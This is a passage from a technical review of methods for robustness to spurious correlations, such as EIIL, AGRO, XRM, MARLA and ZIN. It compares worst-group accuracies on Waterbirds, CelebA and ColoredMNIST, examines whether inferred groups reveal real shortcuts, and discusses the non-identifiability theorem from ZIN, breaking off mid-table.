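Neither AGRO nor a rerun of it is among the baselines in four relevant papers from 2026: *ProME*, the work on neural classification trees, the rank-constrained method of Gourabathina and colleagues, and the reproducibility study of Delzer and Bender. EIIL appears in two of them, with different scores. Garg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both took most of their benchmark baselines from earlier publications, and the two sets of worst-group accuracies do not agree:

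| Method | Waterbirds, Garg | Waterbirds, Wang | CelebA, Garg | CelebA, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 74.9 | 40.3 | 46.9 |
| EIIL | 87.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| DFR | 92.1 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 | 91.4 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

EIIL's 2021 paper reported a score of 78.7% on Waterbirds, eight points below JTT. Garg and colleagues give 87.3%, which would put EIIL just above JTT. They did not run EIIL on Waterbirds and attribute their figure to the same 2021 paper, so the higher score does not come from a newer or better run of the method.

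A mistyped digit would not explain the discrepancy either, because both of EIIL's Waterbirds figures differ from the original. EIIL's average accuracy was 0.4 points below ERM's in the 2021 experiment, but it is 4.2 points below in Garg and colleagues' table (93.1% against 97.3%). Garg and colleagues also attribute a CelebA score to the 2021 paper, whose four datasets did not include CelebA. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures probably came from a later publication, and the table names the wrong paper as their source. Until someone traces them, 78.7% is the figure to use.

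The CelebA score is less consistent across papers. These two tables give 81.3% and 83.3%, while Pezeshki and colleagues listed 77.8% in 2024. The ERM baselines also vary, so a method that reaches 85% on Waterbirds gains 22 points over one ERM figure and 10 over the other.

### Newer methods on the standard benchmarks

The table of Wang and colleagues from August 2026 has the advantage of sorting methods by the group labels they use. These are some of its worst-group accuracies:

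| Method | Use of known groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| EIIL | Choosing a model | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 76.3 |
| CnC | Choosing a model | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 | 82.1 |
| GSR | Fitting the last layer | 92.9 | 87.0 | 71.7 | 83.9 |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
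| Group DRO | Training | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 83.4 |

CnC (correct-n-contrast) adds a loss that pulls together the features of examples from the same class but different inferred groups. GSR retrains the last layer with weights based on how much each training example influences the result.

In the full table, only ERM has a lower average than EIIL. Even EIIL's average overstates what its adversarial search achieved, because its 67.0% on CivilComments came from class labels. XRM nearly matches group DRO's average without an adversary or any group labels.

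ProME's lead comes mostly from CivilComments, where it is seven points ahead of GSR, compared with 0.2 points on Waterbirds. In a separate Waterbirds experiment with matched settings, the variant with ProME's usual way of splitting scored 90.3%, 2.8 points below the 93.1% in the main table. Training choices within one method can therefore change accuracy by more than the gaps between the leading methods.

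AGRO's 96.2% on Waterbirds is higher than all of these scores, but it was apparently measured on validation images, and AGRO used a much larger pretrained network than the ResNet50 that most of the methods in this table use for images. On CelebA, where the larger network gave ERM no advantage, AGRO's 69.2% is far below the recent results.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small test of a simpler method related to EIIL. Within their own training procedure, they split coloured digits by loss instead of by margin, without EIIL's adversarial search, and called this an "EIIL-style" split. It reached 74.1%, compared with 75.8% for ProME. Over ten seeds, both had standard deviations above five points, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

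Garg and colleagues ran the full EIIL procedure on two datasets, with the same tuning budget as their own method, and it gained almost nothing over ERM on either. On the digits with few 8s, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% for EIIL and 93.9% for ERM. On skin lesions that had needed a biopsy, the chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one was 0.877 for EIIL and 0.875 for ERM. Group DRO with the true groups also scored 0.875 there, so the shortcut probably did not limit accuracy.

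Results on a third dataset in their table show the opposite. The dataset has five classes of digits, and 99.5% of the training images have the colour typical of their class. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for ERM, 72.8% for EIIL and 78.5% for group DRO. The neural classification tree, which splits examples by the network's own mistakes, reaches 72.9%. When the shortcut is this dominant, an adversarial split can recover most of the benefit of true groups, but so can a simple split by error. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the trees reach 88.0% and 86.1% without group annotation.

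Gourabathina and colleagues do without groups altogether. Their method, MARLA, starts from a trained ERM classifier and a held-out part of the training data. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Give each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label and γ sets how strongly errors count.
2. Find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
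3. Train a small correction to the classifier's outputs that depends only on those directions, using the same weights.

The weights resemble those of an adversary that looks for high losses, but because p lies between 0 and 1, no example can count for more than exp(γ) times as much as another, however large its loss. The restriction to a few directions also makes it harder to fit individual outliers.

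With no group labels even for validation, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. The comparison covers more than twenty baselines, though some of the scores come from earlier papers. Two of the datasets consist of hospital records, which are closer to the intended use than images of birds on pasted backgrounds. MARLA improved on ERM by 6.1 points for intensive-care patients but by only 0.9 for patients with acute heart disease. JTT and another reweighting method did substantially worse than ERM on the heart-disease data. ERM's worst-group accuracy there was already 93.3%, and methods based on finding errors can do harm when ERM is already accurate on every group.

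### When minority groups have only eight images

The standard benchmarks contain at least dozens of examples of each minority group. Delzer and Bender tested far smaller minority groups. For four of their five tasks they used 800 training images, with eight in each minority group and two in the corresponding validation group. Both classes have a minority group in the symmetric version, while only one does in the asymmetric version. They trained a network with ERM and then continued training it with group DRO.

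The researchers ran group DRO twice, once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they marked the clusters by hand, and in four of nine cases they found none good enough. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

| Task and misleading feature | Version | ERM | True groups | SpRAy groups |
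|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | Symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Brightness of a square; background | Asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling; watermark | Symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Smiling; watermark | Asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | none found |
| Blond hair; gender | Symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | none found |
| Blond hair; gender | Asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | none found |
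| Tumour tissue; hospital's stain | Symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | none found |
| Tumour tissue; hospital's stain | Asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; size | Original data | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

The blond-hair results matter most for adversarial grouping because group DRO gained at most 2.4 points on them even with perfect group labels, compared with more than 40 on the full CelebA data. A grouper that recovered the known groups exactly would have gained no more. The gain was probably this small because the network memorises all eight minority images.

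Model selection was unreliable on the smiling task. Training with SpRAy's groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%, compared with 4.8% for the true groups, even though only 20% of the images in one of SpRAy's minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the validation set. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it cannot distinguish a good model from one that was right by chance.

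Adding new training examples raised worst-group accuracy more than improving the weights on existing ones. Counterfactual knowledge distillation edits each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy on blond hair to 52.1% in the symmetric version and 67.9% in the asymmetric one, without any group labels. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

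## Whether a discovered group reveals a spurious correlation

An adversarial grouper selects examples with high loss, which can have several causes. On Waterbirds, a group might consist mostly of ducks in forests, which the classifier gets wrong because it relies on the background. It might consist of blurred or half-hidden birds, which would be hard for a person to classify too. Or it might mix a duck in a forest, a blurred gull and a mislabelled sparrow, which have nothing in common except that the classifier gets them wrong. Group DRO would give any of these groups extra weight, but only the ducks in forests are counterexamples to the spurious correlation between bird type and background.

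Three pieces of evidence together would show that a group's errors come from such a feature:

1. Someone can name a feature that the examples share, precisely enough to sort new examples by it.
2. That feature correlates with a label in the training data.
3. The classifier's prediction changes when only that feature changes and the correct label stays the same.

Land backgrounds in Waterbirds would pass all three checks, because the feature can be named, 95% of the landbirds have it against 5% of the waterbirds, and moving a duck from a forest to a lake often changes the prediction. Blur can also be named, but it would probably fail the second check because it is likely to be about as common in both classes. The third check is necessary because a feature can correlate with the label without the classifier using it. Someone must still judge whether a feature that passes all three is spurious,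 because the training data cannot show whether its correlation with the label would hold elsewhere.

### AGRO's human study

Paranjape and colleagues tested whether people could see what AGRO's groups have in common. They took the five groups with the highest error rates from each of MultiNLI, SST2 and CelebA. An annotator saw three examples from a group and had to pick which of two further examples came from the same group. The other example came from a different group chosen at random. Ten graduate students who work on machine learning gave 45 answers, three for each group.

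They picked the right candidate 70.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The 70.1% must be slightly wrong, since 31 correct answers out of 45 is 68.9% and 32 is 71.1%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement from 0 at chance level to 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.78. High agreement suggests that the groups are coherent, but it also weakens the statistical evidence. If the three people who saw a group nearly always gave the same answer, right or wrong, the 45 answers contain little more information than 15 would. Someone guessing on 15 questions would get ten or more right 15% of the time.

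The annotators also saw the model's prediction for every example. In the MultiNLI groups printed in the paper, all examples in a group have the same predicted label, while the wrong candidate came from a random group and could have had a different label. If the predictions differed in half the questions, an annotator who looked only at predictions, and guessed when they were the same, would score 75%. The paper mentions no control for this, so the 70.1% is weak evidence that people recognised a shared feature of the sentences or faces.

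The study also used different groups from those AGRO trained with. Paranjape and colleagues made much smaller groups, with fewer than 100 examples each, so that they could examine a whole group at once. The nine groups used for training on MultiNLI average about 23,000 examples. Picking the worst of many small groups also tends to select mislabelled examples, such as the ginger-haired celebrity whom CelebA labels blonde.

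These are the main patterns that the paper describes, with an assessment of whether each feature is valid evidence for the label:

| Dataset | Shared feature | Model's prediction | Is the feature valid evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Antonyms across the two sentences | Contradiction | Partly |
| MultiNLI | Different numbers in the two sentences | Contradiction | Partly |
| MultiNLI | "Only" or "all" in the second sentence | Neutral | Partly |
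| CelebA | Sunglasses | Not blonde | No |
| CelebA | Short hair | Not blonde | No, but it may stand in for gender |
| CelebA | Hats | Not blonde | No, but a hat can hide the hair |
| SST2 | Positive words before a change of tone | Positive | Partly |

Sunglasses are the clearest candidate for a spurious feature, because they are unrelated to hair colour. Hats are more ambiguous. The classifier may have learned that people in hats are seldom blonde, or the hats may hide the hair, which would make these pictures hard to classify for a legitimate reason.

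The language patterns are harder to call spurious. Two sentences that contain opposites often do contradict each other. One printed pair gives 1049 and 1500 as the founding date of the same monastery, and "contradiction" looks like the right answer. In another pair, the first sentence describes an abbey founded in the 12th century and named for a saint who brought Christianity to Scotland 600 years earlier, and the second says the saint did this in the 6th century. The numbers differ but the sentences agree, so the model's answer of "contradiction" is wrong. Similarly, "only" and "all" usually make a claim stronger than the first sentence supports, so "neutral" is often right. The model may err in these groups because it relies too heavily on a useful cue, and a classifier that ignored the cue would probably do worse.

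The SST2 group looks more like a set of hard examples. One reviewer calls going to a film festival rewarding and then says this film is not. Positive words are good evidence of a positive review, but the model failed to account for the shift from praise to criticism.

So AGRO's groups partly meet the first requirement. For the second, Paranjape and colleagues give no figures on how strongly these features correlate with the labels in training. For the third, they asked annotators to make a small edit to each chosen sentence that might change the model's prediction, but they never ran the edited sentences through the model. Many of the edits would not have isolated the feature anyway. One annotator changed "centre" to "west" in a sentence about a hotel, so that it matched the first sentence's "western end". That edit could also change the correct label, so even a model that understood both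 sentences perfectly might change its answer.

### Recovering groups that are already known

Benchmarks offer an easier check, since researchers already know the spurious feature and can count how many of the affected examples end up together. On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of both minority groups into one environment. The landbirds in that environment are on water and the waterbirds are on land, so the pictures share a mismatch between bird and background but no common background. Someone looking through them could easily miss the mismatch without separating the two classes. Creager and colleagues suggest that environments could help people discover where a model fails, but leave this to future work.

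XRM handles each class separately, which makes its groups easier to interpret. Pezeshki and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, an image dataset with no annotated groups. In a random sample of the plane and deer images that XRM's twin networks classified correctly without having trained on them, the planes were in blue skies and the deer were on green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that background colour is spuriously correlated with these classes. This is plausible, but they report neither the strength of the correlation nor a test with altered backgrounds, and an atypical picture of a deer may be difficult to classify for other reasons.

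In the neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues, the hard branches received most of both Waterbirds minority groups and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. These figures are shares of the known groups, but someone inspecting a branch needs to know how much of the branch each group makes up. The easy branch for blond people kept only 74.2% of the blond women. At the training set's proportions, about 1,020 blond men went to the hard branch, and about 5,900 blond women were missing from the easy one. If even half of those women landed in the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there by nearly three to one, and the branch would not look like a group of blond men. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a large, easy group can outnumber the real minority in this way.

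They also made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each branch. On Waterbirds, the easy waterbird branch depended on the water and the hard one on the bird's body. On skin lesions, the easy benign branch depended on a coloured marker around the lesion, and the hard one on the lesion itself. The heatmaps are better evidence of shortcut use than a list of misclassified pictures, but the figure shows only five images per branch and none with the marker removed.

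We also learn little about unknown groups from a match with known ones. Paranjape and colleagues chose their seven COCO classes because earlier work had linked these objects to others, such as ties to cats and toothbrushes to people. As an intermediate test, they could have checked whether AGRO's groups separated ties with cats from ties without them, but they report only accuracy.

### A coherent group can still mislead

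Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether people's explanations of such groups were true. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of images on which an object detector did badly and, as a baseline, random samples of the detector's errors. The groups came from DOMINO, the clustering method that supplies AGRO's starting groups, and from a similar method, PLANESPOT. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector failed. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 new images that fitted it and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical images of the same object.

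Descriptions based on groups from DOMINO and PLANESPOT were correct more often than those based on random errors, so the groups contained useful information. But the number of images in a group that matched a description did not predict whether the description was correct. For example, a group can consist almost entirely of stop signs in snow even though the detector recognises most stop signs in snow. Participants also often described the same group differently.

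AGRO's study measured whether people could recognise a group's members. The check that Johnson and colleagues used would be easy to add. Collecting new pictures of blonde people in sunglasses and measuring how often the classifier gets them wrong would confirm whether the group is error-prone. Editing out the sunglasses would show whether they cause the errors.

### Editing the feature out

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, carried out all three checks on text classifiers. They start from proposed features instead of from groups of errors:

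1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. "The second sentence contains 'never'" would be such a pattern.
2. The programs run on the training data. A pattern survives if it correlates with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The classifier must predict that label unusually often on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label.
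4. A language model edits the pattern out of real examples with as few changes as possible. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation between the sentences is still the same.
5. A pattern counts as exploited if the edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label.

In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. With three equally common labels, that raises the probability of contradiction from about 33% to 59%. This correlation is a property of the dataset, and a classifier trained on that data may or may not use the word.

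The edits showed that, of ten patterns that had passed the statistical checks on MultiNLI, BERT exploited nine and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa did not depend on the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, although both had trained on the same data. In sentiment classification, none of the patterns were exploited, and correcting for them did not help. This fits the interpretation of AGRO's SST2 group as hard examples, although a search for surface patterns could miss a subtler shortcut.

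Ravuru and Srivastava also used the verified patterns as groups to balance the data for retraining the last layer. This raised accuracy on HANS, which tests reliance on shared words, by up to 12.6 points. AGRO had lowered HANS accuracy by 1.5 points, though with a stronger pretrained model. On CivilComments, the automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as last-layer retraining with hand-labelled groups.

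When an example contains several of the patterns, the language model normally removes them together, so the method can attribute to one pattern an effect that another caused. The second language model can also fail to detect a change of meaning. The patterns recovered on MultiNLI, negation and shared words, are well known and almost certainly appear in the language model's training data, so recovering them does not show that the model would propose a shortcut nobody has described.

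### How many errors come from spurious features

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, applied a similar standard to ordinary mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

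Only 1.1% of the errors passed every stage. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed many cases. But the last stage was fairly lenient. With ten images on each side, 30 points is a difference of three images, and a model that is right half the time regardless of the feature would show such a difference 13% of the time. With three models answering independently, about a third of false candidates would get through. These models also answer general questions and were not trained on one skewed dataset, so the share could be much larger for a Waterbirds classifier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a group of errors is due to a spurious feature.

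Other recent methods meet parts of the standard. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names features from automatic captions and checks whether images with a given feature are over-represented among a model's top search results. One model ranked smiling faces too highly in a search for a good person. In a search for "person", 14 of 15 such biases had the same direction in a second set of photographs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by the human-readable concepts that a classifier uses internally, so each group has a name tied to the model's computation. *BiasEdit* (2026) finds attributes that depend statistically on the label, then edits images to create counterexamples for training.

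People can also check groups as they form. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm chose which errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. On several groups of toxic comments, this method reached competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available group labels. An adversarial grouper could supply the candidate groups for such a procedure. Each group would then need a name, a measured correlation and a set of edited examples before it counted as evidence of a spurious correlation.

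## When the data cannot tell a spurious feature from a real one

A feature can have a name, correlate with the label and change the classifier's predictions when edited without being spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to determine whether a feature is spurious, however many examples there are. Their result applies to any method that infers groups from the training data, with or without an adversary.

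### One dataset, two explanations

Their example has a label and two features, each either 0 or 1. It matches ColoredMNIST if the first feature is the shape of a digit and the second its colour. The training data pool two environments of equal size, with no record of which picture came from which. Two processes could have produced them:

1. Shape is the invariant feature. It is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label matches it 75% of the time. The colour then matches the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
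2. Colour is the invariant feature. It is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label matches it 85% of the time. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

Under the first process, colour matches the label 85% of the time on average, so shape and colour both match it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the pictures. Under the second, shape matches the label 75% of the time on average, and 0.85 × 0.75 gives the same figure. The other three cases also come out equal:

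| Matches the label | Process 1: env. 1 | Process 1: env. 2 | Process 1: pooled | Process 2: env. 1 | Process 2: env. 2 | Process 2: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

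The pooled columns are identical, so no calculation on the pooled data can favour one process over the other. If the environments were recorded, the share of pictures whose shape matches the label would easily distinguish the two processes. That share, the sum of the first two rows, is 75% in both environments under process 1, but 80% in the first and 70% in the second under process 2.

The choice matters once the spurious correlation breaks. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of the test pictures. A classifier that follows shape then scores 75% if process 1 is the true one and 10% if process 2 is. A classifier that follows colour scores 10% and 85% respectively. Tossing a coin whenever shape and colour conflict gives 42.5% and 47.5%, both worse than guessing at random.

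### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends the example to any pooled distribution in which the spurious features and the label have non-zero joint probability. The invariant features here are the direct causes of the label. For any such distribution, another process generates the same data distribution but has at least one of the original spurious features among its invariant features.

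The proof reverses the order in which the variables arise. Write Xv for the invariant feature and Xs for the spurious one. The new process draws Xs first, then the label given Xs, then Xv given both. By the chain rule of probability,

P(Xs) × P(Y | Xs) × P(Xv | Y, Xs) = P(Xv, Xs, Y)

so the data look exactly as before, although Xs now causes the label. Each draw is a function of the earlier variables and a fresh random number, which is all that a causal process needs to be. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps one of them for the spurious ones. It deals only with the pooled distribution, but environments are easy to add. The random number behind Xv can favour low values in one environment and high values in the other, as long as the two average out.

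The theorem does not restrict the form of the alternative process. Someone who knows that colour cannot cause the label can rule out process 2. A method can therefore succeed if it has the right assumption built in, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions.

### MCOLOR and the four versions of ColoredMNIST

Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a set of coloured digits that follows process 2, to show the effect in practice. Its pooled training data have the same distribution as ColoredMNIST's, but in MCOLOR colour is the right feature. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

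| Method | Knows the environments | ColoredMNIST (shape is right) | MCOLOR (colour is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the right feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% on ColoredMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, so nothing in training hinted at the collapse.

ERM, LfF and EIIL each train on equivalent data in both columns, so each should learn the same classifier both times. If a classifier follows colour in a fraction c of the pictures where shape and colour conflict, it should score 75 − 65c per cent on ColoredMNIST and 10 + 75c per cent on MCOLOR. ERM's two scores both imply a c of about 0.93, and EIIL's both imply about 0.11. The two scores of such a classifier can add up to at most 95%. IRM's add up to 151% because it is given the environments.

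Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on these two datasets, with the results given earlier, and on two more that swap the strengths of shape and colour:

| Right feature | Match with label | Spurious feature | Match with label in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | Colour | 85% | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | 85% | Colour | 75% | 67 | 82 |
| Colour | 75% | Shape | 85% | 75 | 40 |
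| Colour | 85% | Shape | 75% | 85 | 57 |

XRM scores 34 and 15 points higher than ERM when shape is the correct feature, and 35 and 28 points lower when colour is. In the third row, ERM reaches the best possible score even though the spurious feature is the stronger cue, because colour is much easier to learn.

The size of these gaps is less certain. The first and last rows have the same pooled training distribution, but XRM's scores in those rows add up to 128% and ERM's to 122%, which no single classifier could reach. Something besides the pooled data must have differed between the runs, perhaps the choice of settings. The real trade-off is probably harsher than the one in the table.

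### The assumption that the first feature learned is the wrong one

EIIL, JTT, LfF and XRM all start from a classifier that is assumed to have learned the spurious feature, then train a second one to do well where the first fails. Simplicity bias makes this assumption plausible for backgrounds and colours. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that XRM suits problems where the learner should ignore whatever it picks up fastest.

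The feature that is easiest to learn is sometimes the right one. Colour is a good way to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, and a method that treats the tomatoes that colour misclassifies as a minority group would push the classifier towards a less reliable feature, such as the shape of the stalk. The standard benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because researchers chose them for the fact that ERM learns the wrong feature on them.

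A model can also learn one feature before another because it matches the label more often. In one of the simulations in *ZIN*, both features are single numbers, and the spurious one matches the label about 85% of the time. When the invariant feature matched it 80% of the time, EIIL raised the lowest accuracy across four test environments from ERM's 25.8% to 49.2%. When the invariant feature matched it 90% of the time, ERM reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. To predict whether EIIL would help, a user would have to know which feature was stronger before knowing what the features were.

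### How far the theorem reaches AGRO

AGRO appeared after *ZIN* and aims for a low worst-group loss instead of invariance. Applying the theorem to AGRO is an inference from the two papers, not a published result.

The theorem does not stop AGRO from reaching its own objective, because the worst loss over all permitted groupings depends only on the classifier and the pooled data, not on which feature is spurious. The problem arises when researchers score the classifier on known groups, which do depend on the spurious feature. If colour is spurious, the groups combine label and colour, and a classifier that follows shape gets 75% accuracy in all four. If shape is spurious, the groups combine label and shape, and the same classifier gets 0% in two of them. AGRO would receive equivalent data in both cases, so it could not do well in both.

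Whether AGRO's classifier relied on colour or shape would depend on the grouper. AGRO trains the classifier and the grouper in alternating rounds, and the first classifier round amounts to ERM. The resulting classifier would rely mostly on colour here, so the grouper's first high-loss groups would consist mainly of pictures whose colour contradicts the label. If the grouper separated exactly those pictures from the rest, the classifier with the lowest worst-group loss would use shape alone. That classifier would succeed on ColoredMNIST and fail on MCOLOR, as EIIL does.

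A more powerful grouper that could separate all four kinds of picture in the first table would cause a different problem. With AGRO's usual α of 0.2, the adversary could give 18.75% of the weight to each of the "shape and colour" and "neither" rows, and 31.25% to each of the other two. Shape and colour would then carry no information about the label, so the best classifier against this adversary would give both labels a probability of 50% on every picture, for a loss of 0.69. Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because the bird determines the label, apart from labelling mistakes.

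Paranjape and colleagues also give the grouper features from a network pretrained on other data. These could help AGRO choose the right feature if the pretraining data happen to reflect which one is reliable. But the pretrained network is the same whichever process produced the digits, so it cannot lead AGRO to different answers on ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR.

### Splitting by time, place or other outside information

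Lin and colleagues propose to add information about each example that is neither part of the input nor the label, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, trains a grouper adversarially but lets it see only this auxiliary information, Z. It solves

min over ω, Φ of max over ρ, ω1, …, ωK of R(ω, Φ) + λ Σ over k of [R(k)(ω, Φ) − R(k)(ωk, Φ)]

Here Φ extracts features, ω is the final classifier shared by all environments, and R is the average loss. The grouper ρ uses Z to softly assign each example to K environments, R(k) is the part of the loss from environment k, and ωk is a final classifier fitted to that environment alone. If ωk does better than the shared classifier, the features relate to the label differently in environment k, and the penalty grows. In practice, ρ is a small network that usually forms two environments, and it is frozen before the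 last stage of training.

ZIN's guarantee depends on two conditions. H(Y | A) denotes the lowest possible average loss when predicting the label Y from A.

1. H(Y | Xv, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xv) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z says anything more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature Xs, some ρ gives H(Y | Xs) − H(Y | Xs, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is above zero. At least one split based on Z changes the link between that feature and the label.

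Suppose that in process 1, Z records each picture's original environment. The lowest loss for shape is then 0.562 with or without Z, as the first condition requires. For colour, adding Z lowers it from 0.423 to 0.413, so the second condition also holds, though by only 0.01.

Letting the adversary assign each example freely violates the first condition. It could put all the examples labelled 1 in one environment and all those labelled 0 in the other. The environment would then determine the label, and the lowest loss for shape would fall from 0.562 to zero, making the invariant feature look unstable too. A corollary in *ZIN* covers splits by label, by input and label together, or by an example's position in the dataset. EIIL splits by position, since it learns a separate probability for every example, but it can still work if its reference model has learned the spurious feature.

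Both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for ZIN under some further assumptions, one of which is that no other feature can hide the instability of a spurious one. The proofs cover choosing among predefined features and their linear combinations. Lin and colleagues leave features learned by deep networks as an open problem.

They checked the conditions on simulated data in which the strength of the spurious correlation varied along one of two map coordinates:

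| What the grouper sees | Lowest test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3 |
| Only the coordinate that matters | 77.2 |
| Only the other coordinate | 16.8 |
| The input | 26.0 |
| The input and the label | 58.9 |

AGRO's grouper works from the kind of information in the last row. EIIL scored 58.7% on the same data, almost exactly the same.

On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. The lowest test accuracy was 47.6% for ERM and 50.5% for EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one auxiliary variable, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven, while IRM reached 75.0% when given each person's gender.

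The seven variables were other CelebA annotations that people had to label, including youth, eyeglasses, a big nose and high cheekbones. Some of them are probably proxies for gender, as lipstick was in the early experiments with group DRO. High cheekbones may also violate the first condition, since a smile lifts the cheeks.

In two other tests, Z was information that comes with the data. In the first, ZIN classified land cover from satellite readings, training outside Africa and testing in Africa. With latitude and longitude as Z, it reached 66.1%, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. With climate variables as Z, it reached only 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate itself being informative about land cover. In the second, ZIN predicted the prices of houses built after 1950 from those of older houses, with the year of construction as Z. Its worst squared error was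 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 1.39 for EIIL.

### What known environments can identify

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 examines how much can be learned when the environments are known. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study data with d dimensions, of which k are invariant. They measure diversity, γ, by how far the spurious features shift between environments when the invariant ones stay the same. In their main model, if the link between the spurious features and the label is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant dimensions. A learner with one pooled dataset is in much the same position.

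With more diversity, success requires a number of examples per environment proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed, so two very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. One sufficient condition in the paper requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. A single pair of environments, such as EIIL infers, meets that condition only if there is just one spurious dimension. Fewer environments can still be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

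Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant dimension but no fast algorithm could, if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. Their simulations support the role of diversity, but the evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% between what they call low and high diversity, and ERM's rose from 68% to 84%. To get from low to high diversity, they removed the shared bias towards the usual backgrounds, which makes the task easier for any method.

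Invariance can fail to identify the right features even when the environments are known. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that recovering all the direct causes of the label takes two separate assumptions, one to rule out incomplete sets of causes that are also invariant and another to rule out invariant sets that include effects of the label. The conditions in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also have to exclude the case where spurious features exactly make up for a missing invariant one. In a two-feature example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments were not enough to choose between the first feature alone and both together, but adding a third was.

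These results assume that the invariant feature behaves the same way in both inferred environments, which an adversary cannot guarantee, however different it makes them.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Even a perfect grouper can only divide up the examples it has. The shape-recognition task of Tsirigotis and colleagues uses photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The classifier saw every shape and every colour in training, but each shape in only two to five of the six colours. The test set contained all the combinations in equal numbers, and the figures are average accuracies across them, in per cent.

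| Colours seen per shape | Share of combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
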